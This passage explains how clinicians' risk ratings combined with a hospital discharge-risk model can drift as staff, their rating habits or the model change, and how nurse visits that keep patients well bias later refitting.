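A formula that weights clinicians' answers is fitted to the clinicians who gave them, so it can become less accurate when the staff or their habits change. Trainees move to other wards, and new ones may use the scale differently. Staff who learn that a high rating brings a nurse's visit may start to give more high ratings, and the old weight would then exaggerate the risk. Staff who have worked with the model for months may put less effort into their own estimates. A deferral rule has the same weakness, because it sends patients to the clinician based on past decisions by that clinician or earlier ones.

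Changes to the model also cause problems. If the hospital adds "who manages the medicines?" to its discharge form and to the model, a physician who still raises the estimate for the daughter's move will count it twice until someone tells him about the change. Exchange protocols are less vulnerable because the algorithm corrects the model's replies after every outcome and doesn't assume that future patients will resemble past ones. The other methods need regular checks. The hospital could compare each quarter's adjusted estimates with what happened, but it would notice only large drifts quickly, because the return rate among 100 patients with an adjusted risk of 30% would have a standard error of 4.6 percentage points.

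Nurse visits complicate this check, because when a visit keeps a patient well, the warning that prompted it looks mistaken. Refitting the formula to many such cases would give too little weight to warnings that had led to effective visits, so the hospital needs to record who received a visit and include that information in the refitting.
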